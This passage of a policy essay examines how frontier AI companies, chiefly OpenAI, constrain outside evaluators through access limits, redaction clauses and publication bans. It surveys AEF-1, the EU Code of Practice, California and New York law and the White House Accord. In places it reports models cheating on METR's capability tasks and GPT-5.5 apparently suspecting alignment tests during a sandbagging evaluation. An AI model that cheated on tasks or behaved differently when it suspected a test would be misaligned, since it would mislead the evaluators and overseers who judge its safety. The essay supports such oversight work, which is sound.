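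The case is harder to judge if the model is released after the test but before publication. Transluce expects its public information to concern "assessments conducted on released models", which could exclude a test done while the model was still internal. The rule in the 2025 contract excerpt instead depended on whether the model was public on the proposed publication date. Under that rule, Transluce might only need to wait. But if OpenAI had altered the model in the meantime, it could treat the version that failed as unreleased and answer any criticism by saying the problem was in an old version.

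There are decent reasons for the ban. Competitors would like to know how an unreleased model performs, and publishing its weaknesses might help someone attack OpenAI. The company might also fix the model before customers use it. But a model that a company has never sold can still harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face. Transluce's terms would bar it from publishing the findings that the August investigators could publish about the internal model behind most of that attack. On this point, OpenAI was more open after a publicly known attack than it has agreed to be with evaluators who might find the next problem early.

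Some assessors may not face the same ban. One of Apollo's two planned reports will partly cover internal use of OpenAI's models, and that report would be difficult to write if Apollo could publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Protecting the conclusion but not the evidence

OpenAI's pilots protect an evaluator's conclusions fairly well but its evidence rather poorly. For example, an evaluator might conclude that OpenAI's tests miss a lot of deception. Its evidence would be the transcripts, counts, records and interviews that a reader could use to check that conclusion.

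Editorial control protects an evaluator's conclusions because the evaluator decides what the report says. Apollo's terms also protect them by barring OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. A ban on payment that depends on the result removes one reason for an evaluator to soften a conclusion before writing it. None of these terms gives the public a right to see a transcript or an error rate. Apollo accepts that OpenAI may ask to remove evidence behind its conclusions, and Transluce warns that redactions could limit its ability to share "full evidence for our claims".

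An evaluator also needs protected access to evidence before it reports, since it can't publish a record it never saw. Transluce can request more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes a refusal more embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't supply the missing material. Under the separate terms for internal-only models, the committee receives an unredacted report. This protects both the conclusion and the evidence from OpenAI's managers, but the public sees neither.

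OpenAI's guidance contains two good arguments for letting readers see more of the evidence. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR reviewed how the model had succeeded and excluded the cases in which it had cheated. A reader who saw only the first figure would have thought the model roughly twice as capable as METR did after checking.

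The other example is Apollo's test of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. OpenAI reports that the model kept answering correctly even when a high score might have led its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. But in 52 percent of those cases, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. In comparison cases without that threat, the figure was zero. The reassuring result was accurate, but the model might behave differently if it didn't suspect a test. Apollo could make that point only because OpenAI had let it read and describe the reasoning.

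A trusted evaluator's conclusion is still useful when its evidence isn't published. METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced public debate despite heavy redactions, largely because people had reason to trust METR and Anthropic did not dispute the findings. If a company does dispute a finding, the evaluator is in a much weaker position, because the company can publish whichever internal data support its side and the evaluator can't publish the data that support its own. Boots had a similar advantage over Dong when its employees published her results with their own interpretation.

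A redaction clause should also cover the company's reply. If OpenAI publicly contests a finding, it could be reasonable to let the evaluator publish the confidential evidence needed to respond, or at least show it to a person both sides trust. Transluce's access to the committee partly meets this need, but the committee is on OpenAI's side of the agreement.

### The critics' objections and OpenAI's reply

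The critics mostly objected to the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to speak to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. Apollo Research said that its terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had set out those standards on 30 September in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), where it warned that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence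 on the company's decisions.

The dispute over scope intensified after work began. On 4 December, EconoTimes reported a complaint from Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

Narrow access weakens reassuring conclusions more than alarming ones. Apollo needs only one clear case to show that training encouraged a model to subvert its developers, but it needs to examine nearly all of the training to support OpenAI's claim that this did not happen. Suppose a model's training has five parts and a single fault is equally likely to be in any of them. An evaluator that examines one part will miss the fault four times out of five, even if it never makes a mistake. OpenAI therefore has its own interest in a broader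 scope, because a clean result from Apollo would otherwise prove very little.

The rule on employees may be the most serious restriction. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee therefore can't raise a safety concern privately with the assessors, and few are likely to try after the October dismissals.

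Von Arx argues for talking to employees because they tell evaluators what they're missing. The Hugging Face attack supports her argument, since an evaluator who didn't know that OpenAI's staff had advised against stopping the test would probably not know to ask for records of that advice. Internal messages might reveal such an exchange even if nobody thought to mention it.

OpenAI could fairly object that its messages also contain legal advice, personal matters and secrets unrelated to safety. That is a reason to limit assessors to selected channels or to searches for agreed subjects, but not to exclude the messages altogether.

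OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Ahmad wrote that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review.

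Apollo can study unreleased models and training records, which evaluators of a finished product don't normally see, and no law forced OpenAI to allow this. Mowshowitz made clear that Altman's pledge was still unmet, but he also thought the assessors were credible and their work was valuable. A company that has never hosted outsiders for months at a time may sensibly start with a limited pilot.

The point about standards is weaker, because the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before the pilots, and Transluce is using another of the forum's documents, AEF-1, to report its terms. More importantly, if Altman had meant "employee-like access" to cover only a few approved contacts and one part of a training run, he could have said so in September without an industry standard.

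The evaluators can still complain in public, which was much harder under the 2025 contract because its terms were confidential. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an "essential part" of the pilot. It has already used that right against OpenAI, less than three weeks after the announcement and while still depending on the company for access. Readers of its two reports will know to look for what Apollo wasn't allowed to examine.

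Apollo's pilot is due to last four months, so OpenAI can still widen the scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They have not settled the details, including whether Transluce can publish what it finds in internal-only models.

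## Which standards and laws protect evaluators of frontier models?

If Transluce finds a dangerous flaw in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, its contract with OpenAI determines how much the public will learn. An industry standard could give evaluators better terms to insist on, and a law could override the contract. By December 2026, evaluators had written their own standard, the European Union had a code of practice, California and New York had passed laws on frontier models, and six companies had signed pledges at the White House. The table compares these measures and some proposals that nobody is obliged to follow yet.

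| Instrument | Requires outside evaluation? | Secures publication of adverse findings? | Forbids retaliation? | Protects outsiders or only employees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' own policies | No | No, but an evaluator can refuse bad terms | No | Neither |
| AEF-1 and the forum's 2026 letter | Letter urges it | Letter asks for it, with limited redactions | Letter asks companies not to retaliate | Outsiders, if companies agree |
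| AVERI's and METR's proposals | Recommend audits, and investigations after incidents | No legal force | No legal force | Outsiders, if companies agree |
| Safe harbor proposal (2024) | No | Would make it safer | Yes, if companies adopt it | Outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for signatories, with exemptions | Partly, for models on the market | Yes, for some evaluators and for staff | Both |
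| California's act | No | Only the company's own summary | Yes, for some employees | Only employees |
| New York's act (from January 2027) | No | Only the company's own summary | Not in the act itself | Employees and some contractors, under general labor law |
| White House Accord | Yes, as a voluntary pledge | No | No | Neither |

### Standards that evaluators wrote

METR refuses fees from AI companies, while SecureBio accepts some and discloses which ones. Policies like these help readers judge an evaluator, but they can't require a company to hand over records or allow a report to be published. An evaluator with a strict policy can only turn down bad terms, and the company may then hire a less strict one.

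AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so the evaluators are setting rules for their own trade, as accountants long did. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt the standard.

AEF-1's independence clauses include a check on whether evaluators work for the company and a duty to disclose ownership by the company's competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these clauses miss most of the ways an evaluator can be compromised. The employment check does not cover people who left the company recently, consulted for it or are waiting for a job offer from it. AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, and an evaluator's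 donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

Bak-Coleman illustrates this with a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father's charity funds the group. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that he would lose future invitations if his report were harsh.

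Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The forum could require evaluators to disclose recent jobs and close relatives' shares, and to step aside while they are discussing employment with the company. A total ban on former employees would be less wise, because few people understand frontier models well, and many of those who do learned at the companies that build the models. Evaluators' fear of losing future invitations is the hardest problem, since a standard for evaluators can't make a company invite anyone back.

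The AI Evaluator Forum set out more detailed conditions on access and transparency in its September 2026 letter, which cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms it wants. The Forum says embedded evaluators should have access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' sensitive data. It also says they should be able to speak candidly and one-on-one with relevant staff. Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI, with its list of pre-approved employees, falls well short of this.

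The letter also asks companies to limit non-disclosure agreements and give evaluators prompt, unfiltered communication with the board. Companies would let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Companies could redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. This would rule out Transluce's blanket ban on results about internal-only models, at least as OpenAI has written it. But intellectual property is a broad category at an AI company, so a company could still withhold a lot of evidence.

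The letter is firmer on retaliation, asking for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. These protections would have addressed Dong's and Olivieri's main fears. But the letter doesn't expressly cover a company that stops inviting an evaluator, so Bak-Coleman's objection about future access applies to it too.

### Proposals for audits and safe harbors

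The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wants evaluations to become more like audits in established industries. Auditors would use secure access to confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with agreed standards. AVERI proposes four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

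Readers could use assurance levels to judge how much to trust a report that finds no problems. METR acknowledged that its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report would not be reliable if a developer tried to game it. Most readers will miss such a warning in the middle of a long document, but they could learn to recognize a low assurance level on the first page. Evaluators would still need to disclose their terms with the company, because an assurance level gives little indication of whether the company could edit the report.

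The company would also still choose its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Like the central fund in Gujarat, this body would stop companies from using the fee as a reward, but they could still deny access to the evaluators it supported.

People who test a model without an invitation face different risks. To find out whether a model will help with a crime, a researcher may have to make requests that the company's terms of service prohibit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing vulnerabilities. Companies would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts unfairly, since losing access can also end a project.

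An honest company gives up little by making such a promise, because it could still act against people who steal data or cause damage. But the company could withdraw the promise, which would not bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the researcher accessed. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research. That policy may not cover tests for deception or racial bias, which may not count as security research. A statute would protect researchers more reliably than either the company's promise or the department's policy.

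### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

Audits and safe harbors mostly help evaluators find problems before anyone is hurt. In July 2026, METR published a proposal for independent root-cause investigations after serious AI incidents. These investigations examine why a failure was possible, as well as what happened. OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation excluded the agents' training, so METR and Redwood could describe the attack in detail but could not properly investigate its root causes.

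The US National Transportation Safety Board, which critics of the OpenAI investigation took as their model, can issue subpoenas. An aircraft's manufacturer helps the board establish the facts but does not take part in its analysis. US law bars people from using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk somewhat less by being candid.

An AI company has no such assurance. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI is defending a class action over the Hugging Face attack. A published finding that its managers had been careless could help the people suing it. That gives any company's lawyers an ordinary reason to keep management out of an investigator's scope, even if the company has nothing scandalous to hide. Only a legislature could offer the aviation bargain, in which the company gives up control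 of the investigation and the report can't be used in damages suits. Injured people would then be unable to use the best available account of what went wrong, although they could still gather their own evidence.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks to the public. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, and not from the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they are complying with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025 and Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

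Under the Code, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for serious risks, in addition to doing their own tests. There are two exemptions:

- The company can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model whose risks are acceptable.
- The company can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

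Both exemptions are sensible, since repeating a long evaluation for every small update would be wasteful, and a company can't hire qualified experts if there are none. But the company makes the first judgment about whether its model is similar enough for the first exemption. The second may apply quite often while so few organizations can do the work. A company could also make the second more likely to apply by offering terms that good evaluators won't accept, although the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, could ask to see the terms.

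The Code is vaguer about access. It calls for adequate access, information and time, but leaves much room to argue about what is adequate. The AI Office has also held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator. The workshop report is on the European Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

What happens to an evaluator's findings depends on when the evaluation takes place. Before releasing a model, the company sends the AI Office a report on it, which must cover external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The company attaches any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. A regulator should therefore hear about an adverse finding. The public may get only the company's summary, with sensitive commercial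 information removed.

Evaluators have much stronger rights once the model is on the market. A signatory must give an adequate number of them free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the similarity exemption. It must not take legal or technical action against them for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

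This is the best protection in any of the instruments. With a deadline, the company can delay publication by about six weeks but not block it indefinitely. Dong's accepted paper, by comparison, waited 27 months. But the company can take longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a serious risk. The promise also covers only models on the market, so it would not lift the ban in Transluce's contract.

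The Code protects a company's staff from retaliation as well. EU whistleblower law also covers other people who learn of a breach through their work, including the self-employed, volunteers and the staff of contractors. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, so an evaluator could report a finding to an authority despite a confidentiality clause. Going to the press is riskier, because the law generally protects it only after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent. The law may also offer little help to someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract.

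### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that explains how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier draft for yearly independent audits from 2030.

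The act may still help an evaluator whose findings a company misrepresents. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that redacts a required document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

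The act's protections against retaliation cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. These employees can report a substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protections don't cover outside evaluators who report concerns, or employees who report concerns to them. A METR researcher at Anthropic could not rely on these provisions, and an OpenAI employee who shared a safety concern with METR would apparently not be protected either.

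New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. The act now has similar disclosure rules and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. It does not require them to hire an auditor. The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law protects employees and some individual contractors who report a danger. The labor law is less likely to protect the staff of an outside organization such as Apollo.

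Duball reports that federal legislation is at an impasse and that states have mostly been writing narrower rules on chatbots and automated decisions. Legislators who want compulsory audits can look to laws on other technologies. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, and it forbids audit fees that depend on the result. A platform may remove confidential information from the public version, but regulators get the full report.

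New York City's experience is less encouraging. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use certain hiring software to get a bias audit and publish a summary. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have needed one, since employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. That discretion makes the law very hard to enforce, and the Code's exemption for similar models could create the same problem.

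### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up internal controls, has an internal team check them, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and appoints an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

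President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty and has no enforcement mechanism. In December the companies agreed with the White House that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). No date is set for the auditors to finish.

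Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow scope and receive a favorable report. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is right. Roughly this happened when Evolv helped design the test of its own scanner.

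The Accord also sends the auditor's findings to the board, not to the public. A company could therefore keep a damning report private without breaking any of its promises. In August the White House likewise declined to publish its own framework for vetting frontier models before release, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

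Some supporters of light regulation still approve of the Accord. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. The Accord commits Meta, which rejected the European Code, to outside assessment. A public pledge may also have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives consumers about its safety practices. Andrew Ferguson, who set out the commission's case against Evolv in 2024, is now a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines. But Duball observes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

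### Should publication be compulsory?

None of these standards or laws guarantees that the public can read everything an evaluator finds, and people who want strong oversight disagree about whether any should.

Supporters of compulsory publication point to those who bear the risk. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI's evaluators and no say in what they could disclose, yet it suffered the attack. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, objects to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". An outside test is only slightly better if the company can withhold bad results. Voters and legislators also need to see unfavorable results to judge whether the rules are strict enough and how well the regulator is doing, which they can't do if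 the results go to the regulator in secret.

Opponents have a good argument that much of the evidence about a frontier model is legitimately confidential, and AVERI argues that interpreting it often takes an expert. Anthropic feared that METR's full report would show competitors how to speed up their research. Publishing the prompts that get a model to help make a weapon could be worse than leaving the flaw unknown for another month. These are strong reasons to withhold particular details but much weaker reasons to withhold the conclusion, since a competitor learns little from reading that "the company's tests missed serious deception".

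A harder objection is that companies may stop inviting evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, supports outside assessments only "where appropriate", and METR worried that its own reports would deter future invitations. Suppose companies invite 20 evaluations a year and eight find something serious. The companies allow publication of all 12 favorable reports but only two of the unfavorable ones. Readers would see serious problems in one of every seven published reports, although two of every five evaluations found them.

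If compulsory publication halved the number of invitations, there might be ten evaluations instead of twenty, four of them unfavorable. Readers would see four warnings instead of two and get an accurate idea of how common problems are. But the companies would learn of only four serious problems instead of eight, so the old system could prevent more harm if companies reliably fix what they learn in private. Readers would also be worse off if companies cancelled mainly the evaluations they expected to go badly.

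Private findings can be useful. Anthropic, for example, retrained Claude Opus 4 after Apollo and Anthropic's own staff found problems. The Post Office is a counterexample. Nobody knows which case is more typical of AI companies, and an argument for secrecy that relies on companies behaving well is weakest for those that most need evaluating.

The objection also assumes that companies can refuse to be evaluated. If a law required both the evaluation and its publication, a company could not avoid a bad report by withdrawing the evaluator's invitation. It could still hinder the evaluation, for instance by supplying records late or in a form that is hard to use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results, and a legal right of access would not answer that question. The Center for Democracy and Technology's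 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed requirement could even "do more to protect AI companies than people", because a company could cite a weak audit as proof that it had been careful.

The strongest case is for requiring publication of the evaluator's conclusions, scope and terms, while allowing a short delay for urgent repairs and specific redactions in the evidence. A regulator would receive the full version and could challenge excessive redactions. The Digital Services Act already works broadly this way for online platforms. The European Code includes parts of this arrangement for frontier models, but an evaluator who finds a problem before release still depends largely on the contract for protection.
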